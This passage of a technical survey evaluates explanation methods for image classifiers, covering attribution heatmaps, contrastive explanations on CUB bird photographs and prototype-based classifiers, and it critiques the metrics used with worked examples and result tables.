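$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

Three such units detect a colour by its red, green and blue values. For an orange with the values 255, 127 and 0, the network adds the three outputs and subtracts 2. A pixel of exactly this orange gives 3 − 2 = 1. If one value differs, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. Later layers count the matching pixels, and this count is the class score.

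Every orange pixel therefore counts equally towards "orange". After softmax, pixels of the other patch colours lower the probability of "orange", and the background has no effect. Because the network was not trained, the test requires no assumptions about what it learned.

The researchers compared heatmaps with this answer using versions of precision and recall that weight each pixel by its score. A method passed if the F1 score, which combines the two, was at least 0.5. This cut-off is arbitrary, but some of the results are informative:

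- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the fill was the true background colour, a dark grey with the value 20 in each channel. They failed with black, although the two colours look almost the same.
- LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into regions. It failed with one standard procedure and passed with two others.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for the class with evidence against it.
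- Grad-CAM passed when the test considered only positive evidence and used a blurred version of the answer to allow for its low resolution.

Attribution methods are supposed to work on any network of a suitable type, so one clear failure refutes that claim. Passing a test proves much less. Zhang and colleagues admit that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. For example, it ignores a pixel that is a single shade off, whereas trained networks usually tolerate such differences.

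In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) test explanation methods on convolutional networks and Vision Transformers designed so that the correct explanations are known. They report that methods often highlight every instance of a feature even when only some of them affect the output. They also report that methods fail to explain a label that depends on a feature being absent, and that heatmaps are not equally accurate for positive and negative evidence. Zhou and colleagues found related problems with absent watermarks in real bird photographs, as did Zhang and colleagues with DeepSHAP's signs. These test designs have little in common, so the weaknesses are unlikely to come from any one of them.

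### Whether the results carry over to CUB and ImageNet

Evaluators usually want to rank methods for use on photographs, and tests on toy birds or mosaics probably cannot provide that ranking. FunnyBirds species, which the networks classify with 94% to 100% accuracy, differ in large, clearly separated parts, while real sparrows differ in faint markings that vary with age, season and light.

Hesse and colleagues say their findings "appear to translate well to real data". They base this on agreement with earlier papers, for example on the strengths of Integrated Gradients and B-cos. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which hardly changed the results. This is only mildly reassuring, because the networks had learned to ignore these additions and the species still differed in the same 26 parts.

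The same team's single-deletion test on ImageNet measures nearly the same thing as FunnyBirds correctness, so the two can be compared more directly. The table gives both results, with FunnyBirds correctness converted back to a correlation. The last four methods explain a ResNet-50.

| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| B-cos | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, from zero on ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.20 |
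| RISE | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.83, but six methods are too few to establish much. Part of the agreement comes from the two self-explaining classifiers at the top. Grad-CAM, the main exception, ranks third on ImageNet, where the regions are 56 pixels wide, and fifth on FunnyBirds, where Hesse and colleagues suspect that the small parts disadvantage coarse methods. Real bird markings are also small, so the FunnyBirds result may be the better guide for CUB.

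The results for Integrated Gradients disagree more sharply. It was the best general method on FunnyBirds, but Fresz and colleagues found it close to chance on most mosaic measures, with noisy heatmaps. This may be because FunnyBirds adds up positive and negative scores within each part, so noise largely cancels out, whereas the mosaic measures count them separately. The mosaic rankings also mostly differed between datasets, although all the photographs came from ImageNet. On FunnyBirds, Grad-CAM had the highest average of the four methods on VGG16 and the second lowest on the Vision Transformer. A ranking that changes this much with the network cannot be expected to hold for a different network and different images.

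Specific weaknesses seem more likely to carry over than rankings. Zhang and colleagues applied the same methods to a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, and again the heatmaps highlighted different objects when the fill changed. These were only examples, and they had no known answer, but they match the results from the hand-built network. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

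Zhou and colleagues suggest a "dry run", in which developers test their attribution method on a network certain to use a known feature before applying it to the real one. The team with the bird classifier could do this with the same photographs and type of network. Because CUB has too few photographs of any two species, the team could instead give every training photograph one of two random labels and add a dark spot 12 pixels wide to those with the first label. If a ResNet-50 then predicts the labels of new photographs almost perfectly, it must be using the spot.

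Even if Grad-CAM marked only the right cell of its grid, at most 14% of its attribution would fall on this spot, because a cell covers 1,024 pixels and the spot covers 144. A random map would put 0.3% there. The team should judge the result against those two figures. A good result would show that Grad-CAM can find a small feature in bird photographs, but an added spot is probably easier to detect than a natural marking. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to add more realistic features.

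## Testing why one class was chosen over a similar one

A Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while a sooty albatross has a black throat and a black bill. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) uses this pair to show what an explanation should pick out when two classes look alike. A heatmap that covers the whole bird may explain why a classifier chose an albatross, but not why it chose Laysan rather than sooty. A contrastive explanation names a rival class and shows what favoured the chosen class over it. Apart from the contrastivity score in FunnyBirds, the tests described so far examine one class at a time, so they cannot show whether a heatmap explains the choice between two classes.

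*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a small experiment on whether heatmaps differ by class. Its method, SAMP, resembles Integrated Gradients but chooses a path that concentrates the attribution on few pixels. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CUB, picked five photographs of different species, and computed a heatmap for each of the five species on each photograph. The five heatmaps for the correct species were the most prominent, but the twenty for the wrong species also showed some activity. Zhang and colleagues concede that the heatmaps are not yet fully separated by class. They judged the heatmaps by eye and did not compute a score.

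A classifier may count the long wings that two albatross species share as evidence for either one, so activity for the wrong class isn't necessarily an error. To find out why the classifier chose one species over the other, an evaluator needs an explanation that takes both into account.

### Swapping regions between photographs

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with one photograph that the classifier gives the chosen label and another that it gives the rival label. Their program copies small regions from the second photograph into the first until the label changes. The result, called a counterfactual explanation, shows what would have had to be different for the classifier to choose the rival.

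The copying takes place inside the network. In the VGG-16 they trained on CUB, the last convolutional layer divides a photograph into 7 by 7 cells. If $f(I)$ and $f(I')$ are the cells of the two photographs, the mixture is

$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

where $a$ is 1 for each cell to be replaced and 0 for the others, $P$ rearranges the rival's cells so that any of them can go anywhere, and $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell. The program tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps, keeps the one that raises the rival's probability most, and repeats the search until the rival wins. Because it picks one swap at a time, it may need more swaps than the smallest possible number.

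On CUB, the label changed after 7.4 swaps on average when the rival was a random species, and after 5.3 when it was a species with similar attributes. The swapped regions lay on the bird 97% of the time, and near a labelled body part 75% of the time in the first photograph and 80% in the second.

Goyal and colleagues also checked whether the explanation depends on the rival species or on the particular photograph of it. The program's first choice of cell in the original photograph stayed the same 78% of the time when they used a different photograph of the same rival, but only 42% of the time when they changed the rival species. An ordinary heatmap ignores the rival, so its peak would stay the same in both cases.

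They call their explanations faithful by design because the program runs every swap through the real classifier. This guarantees that the swaps change the label, but a mixture of cells from two birds may be as unlike the later layers' training inputs as cells from a photograph with black patches. In a test where the right cells were known, the method found them every time, but each image contained only a single circle, square or triangle.

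The swaps can also be hard to interpret. The two regions showed the same body part in only 20% of swaps on CUB. In one example, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The network may respond to legs where the head should be, but this doesn't help a person understand how the two species differ.

### Combining three heatmaps

SCOUT avoids the search by combining heatmaps. Let $h_c$ be the heatmap for the chosen class, $h_r$ the one for the rival, and $h_s$ a heatmap for the classifier's confidence. The contrastive score of location $p$ is

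$$d(p) = h_c(p)\,\Big(\max_q h_r(q) - h_r(p)\Big)\,h_s(p)$$

A location scores highly if it supports the chosen class, gives little support to the rival, and makes the classifier confident. Suppose the throat of a Laysan albatross scores 0.8 in the chosen class's heatmap, 0.1 in the rival's and 0.9 in the confidence heatmap, while the back scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. If the rival's highest score anywhere is 0.8, the throat gets 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.504 and the back gets 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.7) × 0.3 = 0.024. Without the confidence heatmap, the scores would be 0.56 and 0.08, so the throat would score 7 times as high as the back instead of 21 times.

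Wang and Vasconcelos tried three measures of confidence, including the highest class probability. The best results came from a separate network trained to predict how easy a photograph is to classify. To complete the explanation, SCOUT computes a second map on a photograph of the rival class, with the two classes swapped.

The researchers scored these maps with an answer key made from CUB's part and attribute labels. For each body part, they describe a species by how often each attribute occurs, for instance how often annotators called the throat white. If $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are these distributions for two species, the part's dissimilarity is

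$$\alpha = \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\phi_a \,\|\, \phi_b) + \mathrm{KL}(\phi_b \,\|\, \phi_a)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\phi_a \,\|\, \phi_b) = \sum_t \phi_a(t) \ln\frac{\phi_a(t)}{\phi_b(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the attributes. Suppose annotators call one species' throat white 90% of the time and black 10% of the time, and the reverse for the other species. The dissimilarity is about 34. For a belly that is white 60% of the time in one species and 50% in the other, with black making up the rest, it is about 1.04. Identical distributions give exactly 1.

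The answer key contains the 80% of combinations of a part and two species that have the highest dissimilarity. For a given pair of species, precision is the share of parts in the marked region that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's parts that are in the marked region. Part IoU is the number of parts that the regions in the two photographs share, divided by the number of parts that appear in either region.

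Wang and Vasconcelos chose the rival species at random to imitate beginners. To imitate experts, they used the species predicted by AlexNet, a small older network, because it tends to confuse species that look alike.

| Network and rival | Precision, Goyal | Precision, SCOUT | Part IoU, Goyal | Part IoU, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, random | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| VGG16, similar | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
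| ResNet-50, random | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, similar | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

SCOUT had the higher precision throughout. It was also more than 50 times as fast on ResNet-50 and 1,000 times as fast on VGG16. Recall was never above 0.16, because each region was only one cell, which covered about 0.5% of the photograph on VGG16 and 2% on ResNet-50.

The precision figures for random rivals are close to chance. Since the key contains 80% of all the combinations, a body part picked at random would be in it about 80% of the time. SCOUT's 0.81 and 0.84 are barely above this level, and the region swaps are slightly below it. Similar species have fewer parts in the key, so the chance level for them is lower, but Wang and Vasconcelos don't report it. Anyone who uses this test should compute the precision of randomly chosen parts for the same pairs of species.

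### Requiring the same body part

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, keep the region swaps but discourage the program from exchanging a head for a pair of legs. A second network, trained without labels, describes each cell by a list of numbers that tends to be similar for cells showing the same body part. If $u_i$ is the description of cell $i$ in the first photograph and $u'_j$ that of cell $j$ in the rival's, the estimated probability that they match is

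$$L_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u'_j / \tau)}{\sum_{m} \exp(u_i \cdot u'_m / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is 0.1 and $m$ runs over all the rival's cells. The program then looks for the swap with the highest value of $\log P_r + 0.4 \log L_{ij}$, where $P_r$ is the rival's probability after the swap. It also searches several photographs of the rival, since a single one may not show the relevant part clearly. To save time, it considers only the 10% of cell pairs that match best.

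They report three measures on CUB: how often the selected regions contain a labelled body part (Near-KP), how often the two regions contain the same part (Same-KP), and how many swaps are needed to change the predicted label. The table gives Near-KP and Same-KP for a single swap, or for a SCOUT region of the same size. The alternative classes are the species the classifier most often confuses with the correct one.

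| Method | VGG-16: Near-KP / Same-KP | ResNet-50: Near-KP / Same-KP |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 68.1% / 18.1% | 43.0% / 4.4% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 67.8% / 17.2% | 61.4% / 11.5% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 73.5% / 39.6% | 71.7% / 36.1% |

With VGG-16, Vandenhende and colleagues' full method needed 3.9 swaps to change the label, compared with 5.5 for the original, but this improvement came from the extra photographs. When they added only the same-part requirement, Same-KP over all swaps rose from 8.3% to 22.0%, but the number of swaps also rose from 5.5 to 6.8. Because the requirement comes from the second network and not the classifier, it makes the explanation easier to understand but takes more swaps to reach the rival label. The researchers maintain that the explanations remain faithful because the second network never affects the classifier's output. Each swap's effect does depend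 only on the classifier, but the choice of which swaps to show now also depends on the second network.

SCOUT did much worse than the original region swaps on ResNet-50 in this comparison, although Wang and Vasconcelos had found it slightly more precise on the same type of network. The two comparisons used different measures and different ways of choosing rivals, so neither ranking is safe to generalise. Near-KP is also a weak test of contrast, because a region on the back of an albatross counts as a success even if the two species have identical backs.

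### Teaching people to tell two species apart

A good contrastive explanation should help a person learn to tell two species apart. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student learned two species from nine training photographs and then classified five new ones without help. After a wrong answer during training, one version of the program only marked the answer wrong, another added a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third showed the swapped regions in both birds.

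Average test accuracy was 71.1% with no explanation, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 78.8% with the region swaps. The region swaps' advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and their advantage over Grad-CAM only at the 51% level, which is very weak evidence. In a smaller study of nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, the region swaps raised accuracy from 61.7% to 72.4%.

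Wang and Vasconcelos point out that the students could also have learned from the rest of the photograph, because the program only drew boxes around the regions. They therefore darkened everything outside the marked regions and taught people to distinguish the hooded warbler from the Kentucky warbler. After training, accuracy was 95% with SCOUT, 77% with the whole photograph visible and 60% with random regions. The lower accuracy with random regions shows that the choice of region mattered, but the result comes from a single pair of species.

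Vandenhende and colleagues repeated the test with 155 pairs and 25 paid online workers. With randomly chosen photographs, accuracy was 80.5% for their method, 77.4% for SCOUT and 76.7% for the original region swaps. When they selected photographs on which their method had the greatest advantage in matching body parts, the figures were 82.1%, 62.8% and 64.3%. This suggests that mismatched parts can seriously mislead learners. Because the selection favoured their method, the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the methods compare on typical photographs.

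Only Goyal and colleagues compared a contrastive explanation with an ordinary heatmap. The claim that contrast itself helps people learn to identify birds therefore depends on a difference of 4.5 percentage points that could easily be due to chance.

### Traits from a field guide

An answer key for contrastive explanations has to include the traits that distinguish the two species. *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) states that CUB's part and attribute labels are not enough to separate very similar pairs, such as the Bohemian and the cedar waxwing. If so, the answer key that Wang and Vasconcelos built from those labels is least reliable for these pairs, which matter most. *Less Is More* does not test the claim, but an evaluator could by training a simple classifier on the attribute labels alone and checking how often it confuses the two waxwings.

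Kondapaneni and colleagues made their own annotations for the Bohemian and cedar waxwings and the white-throated, white-crowned and song sparrows. They took two to four distinguishing traits per species from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online field guide and outlined each visible trait in 60 photographs per species. The traits include the Bohemian waxwing's white wing stripes, the cedar waxwing's yellow belly and the song sparrow's whitish moustache stripe.

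Kondapaneni and colleagues used these outlines to test methods that give several heatmaps per photograph. To score a method on a trait, they took the highest IoU between the outline and any of the method's heatmaps for each photograph, then averaged over the photographs. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which computes a separate heatmap for each unit in the network, had the highest average when it could use 300 heatmaps. Their own method, which compresses those 300 into 10, came second. CRP limited to its top 10 heatmaps did much worse, because many of them marked the same feature.

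Scoring only the best of a method's heatmaps favours methods that produce more of them, since a larger set is more likely to include one that fits the outline by chance. A fair control would be to score the best of an equal number of random blobs.

IoU can also be low when the heatmaps mark the right pixels. For the Bohemian waxwing, the compressed heatmaps put the two white wing stripes in separate maps. If the stripes are the same size and each map covers one exactly, each map's IoU is only 0.5. For the white-crowned sparrow, one heatmap combined the orange beak with the striped crown, which the field guide lists as separate traits.

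Every method scored poorly on the white area under the cedar waxwing's tail. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't detect it, but the methods may have missed it. Conversely, some groups of similar heatmaps matched none of the annotated traits. The researchers later found a field guide description that fit one group, the white wing bars of the white-throated sparrow. Another group reminded them of a passage about waxwings perching at the tips of thin branches to reach fruit. A field guide describes so much about a bird that a search after the fact will often find a match, so these matches are weaker evidence than matches to traits chosen in advance.

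The outlines record what an expert would look at, so agreement with them measures plausibility. They also describe each species on its own, but a test of "song sparrow rather than Lincoln's sparrow" would need the traits that separate those two species, which may differ from those that separate a song sparrow from a white-throated sparrow.

### Matching the score to the question

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) classifies explanations by whether the user's question names an alternative and whether it concerns a single class or a group of related classes. Ordinary deletion scores cover the question "Why a Laysan albatross?", and the paper proposes four new scores for other questions.

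| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Why a Laysan albatross and not a sooty one? | Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) |
| Why a Laysan and not another albatross? | Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) |
| Why an albatross? | Pointwise Group Score (PGS) |
| Why an albatross and not a gull? | Contrastive Group Score (CGS) |

All four are areas under a deletion curve. The fill is black, and the steps run from the top 10% of the heatmap to the top 90%. Let $P_k(x_\alpha)$ be the probability of class $k$ when the top share $\alpha$ is black, and let $\Delta_k$ be how far that probability has fallen from its original value. If $c$ is the chosen class, $r$ the rival, and a bar denotes the average over a group, the four curves are

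$$\mathrm{CCS}: P_c(x_\alpha) - P_r(x_\alpha) \qquad \mathrm{CGC}: \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_c - \bar\Delta_{\text{others}}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PGS}: \bar\Delta_{\text{group}} \qquad \mathrm{CGS}: \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar\Delta_{\text{group}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{rival group}}\big)$$

Suppose covering the throat lowers the probability of "Laysan albatross" from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises the probabilities of two other albatross species from 0.1 to 0.35 each. At this point, the CGC curve equals ½(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.375. Covering a wing that looks the same in all three species would give a lower value, because the other two probabilities would rise less.

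Elisha and colleagues produce heatmaps for these questions by applying existing methods to the difference between two classes' scores. Contrastive Grad-CAM, for example, uses the gradient of $S_c - S_r$ and leaves out the final ReLU. Since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, the contrastive heatmap is the chosen class's heatmap minus the rival's. If the bird's back scores 3 for both albatrosses, it gets 0, while a throat that scores 2 for Laysan and −1 for sooty gets 3.

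In its published form, CCS can give a high score to a heatmap that marks no evidence. The formula covers the regions that favour the rival over the chosen class, which is the reverse of the user's question, and counts a larger remaining gap between their probabilities as better. If the probabilities start at 0.8 and 0.1, a heatmap that marks only empty sea may leave the gap at 0.7 for most of the test and so score highly. Subtracting the original gap would remove this advantage.

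The experiments used ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two Vision Transformers on ImageNet and two other datasets of everyday photographs. For each photograph, the rival was the second most probable class in the same group, such as a convertible for a sports car. The table shows the ImageNet results for ResNet-50.

| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
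| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, so any one of the four scores would give the same ranking. Some of the same researchers worked on the winning method. The tables include only the version of each method adapted to the question, so they do not show whether a contrastive heatmap scores better than an ordinary one.

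Elisha and colleagues infer from the higher PGS and CGS values that groups are easier to explain than single classes. But the four formulas have different ranges, so their values are not comparable. The PGS values are also puzzling because, if the table is in percent, no method could score above 20 with the published formula. Each group has at least five classes whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average fall in probability cannot exceed 0.2.

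The framework is still useful because it makes evaluators state which question a heatmap is meant to answer. Applying its scores to birds would require care in choosing the fill. Elisha and colleagues report that other fills gave similar trends on their datasets, but blacking out the white throat of a Laysan albatross gives it the black throat of a sooty albatross.

### Written reasons

A written explanation can name the difference between two similar classes, for example "because it has a white throat". Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to write such sentences about CUB photographs and proposed a class-relevance score for them. They ranked all the species by how well people's descriptions of each one matched the sentence, then checked how high the correct species came. The score penalises a sentence that would fit any albatross.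 However, a sentence can score well by repeating what is typical of the species, whether or not the classifier used it.

Later work by Hendricks and colleagues tried to explain why an image was classified as one species rather than a similar one. According to Wang and Vasconcelos, the method takes phrases from descriptions of the other species and checks whether they match the photograph. Goyal and colleagues object that a separately trained model writes the explanation, so it may not reflect how the classifier made its decision.

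Vandenhende and colleagues connect the written reasons more closely to the classifier. They take the cell that their program swaps first, detect which body part it shows, and estimate how much each attribute of that part contributed to the change of label. The attribute that contributed most becomes the written reason. It counts as correct if CUB's labels assign it to only one of the two species. By this measure, 74.5% of the reasons were correct with their region swaps, 67.0% with those of Goyal and colleagues, and 46.7% with SCOUT.

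The test uses a cleaned list of 77 attributes, in which a species has an attribute if more than half of its labels mark it as present. The test therefore checks whether the reason is a real difference between the species, so a reason could look correct even if the classifier relied on something else. The same problem would arise with a vision-language model that labels a photograph "Laysan albatross" and cites the white throat. An evaluator could edit the photograph to make the throat black and leave the bill yellow. If the label and its probability hardly change, the model probably did not rely on the throat.

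## Testing classifiers that explain themselves with parts and concepts

Most of the explanations discussed so far come from a procedure applied to a classifier after training, and they can be wrong about what the classifier did. Self-explaining classifiers are meant to remove that risk by computing the label from a short list of parts or traits, which also serves as the explanation.

### How ProtoPNet reaches a label

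ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) appeared in 2019, and most later prototype classifiers build on it. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, set out its steps:

1. A convolutional network divides the photograph into a grid of cells, for example 7 by 7, and describes each cell with a list of numbers $z$.
2. The program compares every cell with every prototype $p$, a learned list of the same length. On CUB, each species usually has ten prototypes of its own.
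3. For each prototype, the program keeps the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

The similarity depends on the squared distance between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}(z, p) = \ln\frac{\lVert z - p\rVert_2^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 4 give similarities of 2.40, 0.69 and 0.22. Suppose the first two belong to song sparrow prototypes with a weight of 1, and the third to a Lincoln's sparrow prototype with a weight of −0.5. The song sparrow score is then 2.40 + 0.69 − 0.11 = 2.98.

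Training pulls each prototype towards patches of its own species and away from patches of other species. The program then replaces the prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of that species. ProtoPNet can therefore show a user a patch from the new photograph beside one from a training photograph and present the two as looking alike.

Later designs change some of these steps. ProtoPool lets species share prototypes. PIP-Net treats each of the network's feature maps as a prototype instead of storing prototypes separately. It allows no negative weights and is trained to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype.

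Concept bottleneck models use named traits instead of patches. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) describes them as networks that must predict human concepts before reaching a decision. A bird classifier of this kind might first predict "white throat" and "yellow bill", then compute the species from those predictions alone.

### The claim of faithfulness and its two gaps

Proponents of these designs argue that the explanation must be faithful because it is the classifier's own computation. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) describes transparency as a constraint built into the classifier rather than an approximation made afterwards.

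The last step of ProtoPNet largely fits this description, since anyone can check a weighted sum. When Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB, 99.3% of the 400,000 last-layer weights were practically zero. That leaves about 14 prototypes per species, few enough for a person to go through.

Users normally see only the few strongest prototypes, but the others can also affect the classification. Janusz and colleagues built ProtoQuant, a prototype classifier that leaves the underlying network unchanged and learns a fixed vocabulary of prototype patches. On CUB, its accuracy was 87.8% with the whole vocabulary and 67.2% when they limited each species to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes. Further training with this limit brought the accuracy back to 86.1%. A short explanation can therefore be nearly complete, but only if the classifier has been trained to use only a few prototypes.

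The earlier steps are less reliable. The displayed patch may not be what raised the similarity. Even if it is, the network may rate two patches as similar for a reason a person would not guess by looking at them.

### Whether the displayed patch raised the similarity

ProtoPNet finds the patch to display by enlarging its 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. This assumes that each cell depends only on the part of the photograph it covers. In a deep convolutional network, a cell depends on a much larger area, so a branch near the bird's head could raise the similarity of the cell that covers the beak.

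An evaluator can test for this by altering the photograph outside the displayed patch. If only the patch matters, nothing should change. Sacha and colleagues turned this idea into the spatial misalignment benchmark. If $s$ and $s'$ are a prototype's similarity before and after the alteration, and $B$ and $B'$ are the boxes around the displayed patch, two of its measures are

$$\mathrm{PAC} = \frac{|s - s'|}{s}, \qquad \mathrm{PLC} = 1 - \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}$$

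PAC is the change in a prototype's activation. If the similarity falls from 2.4 to 1.8, PAC is 25%. PLC is the change in the prototype's location. If a 60-by-60-pixel box moves 20 pixels to the side, the old and new boxes share 2,400 of the 4,800 pixels they cover together, so PLC is 50%. The benchmark also measures how many places a prototype moves in the ranking of all prototypes (PRC) and how much accuracy falls.

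Janusz and colleagues report these results, apparently for CUB:

| Classifier | PAC | PLC | PRC | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% / 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% / 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% / 75.8% |
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.3 | 87.9% / 86.2% |
| ProtoViT, transformer | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4% / 82.8% |
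| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.1% | 0.4% | 13.7 | 83.7% / 67.2% |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.1% | 20.3% | 0.2 | 85.2% / 84.9% |

ProtoPNet's similarities changed by almost a quarter even though the patches that supposedly explained them were intact. This is strong evidence against the claim that the displayed patch is the whole reason for a similarity. The measures need to be read together, because InfoDisent's similarities and patches hardly moved, yet it lost more accuracy than any other classifier in the table.

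Janusz and colleagues claim that ProtoQuant reduces PAC by several orders of magnitude, but the table doesn't show this for every comparison. TesNet had a lower PAC than ProtoQuant's convolutional version, and InfoDisent nearly matched the transformer version.

PAC also depends on the formula for similarity. ProtoQuant passes its similarities through a sharp softmax, which can make changes look smaller. Suppose a cell's similarities to two prototypes are 0.8 and 0.5, and the program multiplies them by 20 before the softmax. The first prototype's score is 0.998. If its similarity falls to 0.7, the score is still 0.982, so a 12.5% fall in similarity produces a PAC of 1.6%. ProtoQuant's small loss of accuracy is better evidence of stability than its PAC.

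Schlinge and colleagues narrowed the gap by replacing the enlarged grid with Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces a prototype's similarity back through the network to individual pixels. They drew a box around the top 5% of pixels and added noise to everything outside it. The boxes fitted PIP-Net best and ProtoPool worst, and ProtoPNet's similarities still depended on a larger area than the method had marked.

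### Whether similarity means what a person sees

Even when the displayed patch did raise the similarity, the network may not have matched the feature that stands out to a person. If both patches show a striped crown, a person will assume that the network matched the stripes, but it may have matched the colour, the sharpness of the image or a pattern too faint to notice.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this weakness in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). According to Schlinge and colleagues, Hoffmann's team found that ProtoPNet has trouble with compression artefacts and adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network. Two patches that look identical to a person can differ greatly in their similarity to a prototype. Hoffmann's team presented this as a problem to be aware of and did not reject prototype classifiers altogether.

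Schlinge and colleagues then made several mild changes at once to the whole photograph. They raised brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shifted the hue, added noise and a slight blur, and compressed the file. PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable, as expected of a network trained to match altered versions of a patch. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on NICO, a set of animal photographs with varied surroundings, than on CUB or Stanford Cars. Schlinge and colleagues infer that ProtoPNet relies on simpler features when the classes are easy to tell apart. If so, a test on birds may overstate how stable its prototypes are on coarser categories.

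A prototype can also stand for several things at once. Michalski and colleagues show examples from PIP-Net in which one prototype combines throats and heads of different colours. They find such cases by comparing the patches that best match a prototype and looking for groups of closely similar patches. If there are at least two separate groups, each with two or more patches, they treat the prototype as inconsistent and offer to split it in two. An evaluator could run the same check without part labels, but it measures similarity using the network's own features, so it would miss groups that look different to a person but have similar features.

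### Consistency, stability and purity

CUB's part locations make it possible to check automatically whether a prototype keeps to one part of the bird. Suppose prototype $j$ has a displayed patch in each of $N_j$ test photographs of its species, and $n_{jk}$ of these patches contain body part $k$. The prototype is consistent if

$$\max_k \frac{n_{jk}}{N_j} \ge \mu$$

where $\mu$ is a cut-off, and the classifier's consistency is the share of its prototypes that pass. If a song sparrow prototype lands on the beak in 27 of 30 photographs, its share is 90%, and it passes a cut-off of 80%. Another prototype that lands on the tail in 21 of 30 has a share of 70% and fails. A classifier with only these two prototypes would have a consistency of 50%.

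Stability is the share of photographs in which a prototype stays on the same body part after the evaluator adds random noise. If a beak prototype does so in 24 of 30 photographs, its stability is 80%.

Purity is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the part most common among them. If eight of the ten show the beak, the purity is 0.8. This is an easier test than consistency because it leaves out the weaker matches. The beak prototype could have a purity of 1 even though it misses the beak in three of the 30 photographs.

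All three measures depend on the size of the patch. A patch that covered the whole bird would contain the beak in every photograph that shows it, so the prototype would count as perfectly consistent. Evaluators should therefore use the same patch size for every classifier and include a control, such as a patch of that size in the centre of each photograph.

The measures also don't show why the prototype matched. A prototype that always matches the beak region may be responding to the beak's shape, its colour or the bright sky behind it. A high score is evidence that people can name the prototype, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

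### Results from 2025 and 2026

Carretero and colleagues compared their prototype classifier, OPAL, with several others. OPAL gives each species five fixed directions at right angles to those of all other species, and makes the prototypes compete for each cell. The table shows accuracy, consistency and stability on CUB, in percent.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
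| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 50.5 | 75.9 |

Training that resembles the test probably contributed to two of the best scores. LucidPPN was trained with part outlines from another model, which encourages each prototype to match only one part. PIP-Net was trained with altered patches, which should help it ignore noise.

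Accuracy is a poor guide to consistency and stability. When Carretero and colleagues removed OPAL's rule that only the best cell counts and its competition between prototypes, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but consistency and stability each fell by about ten points.

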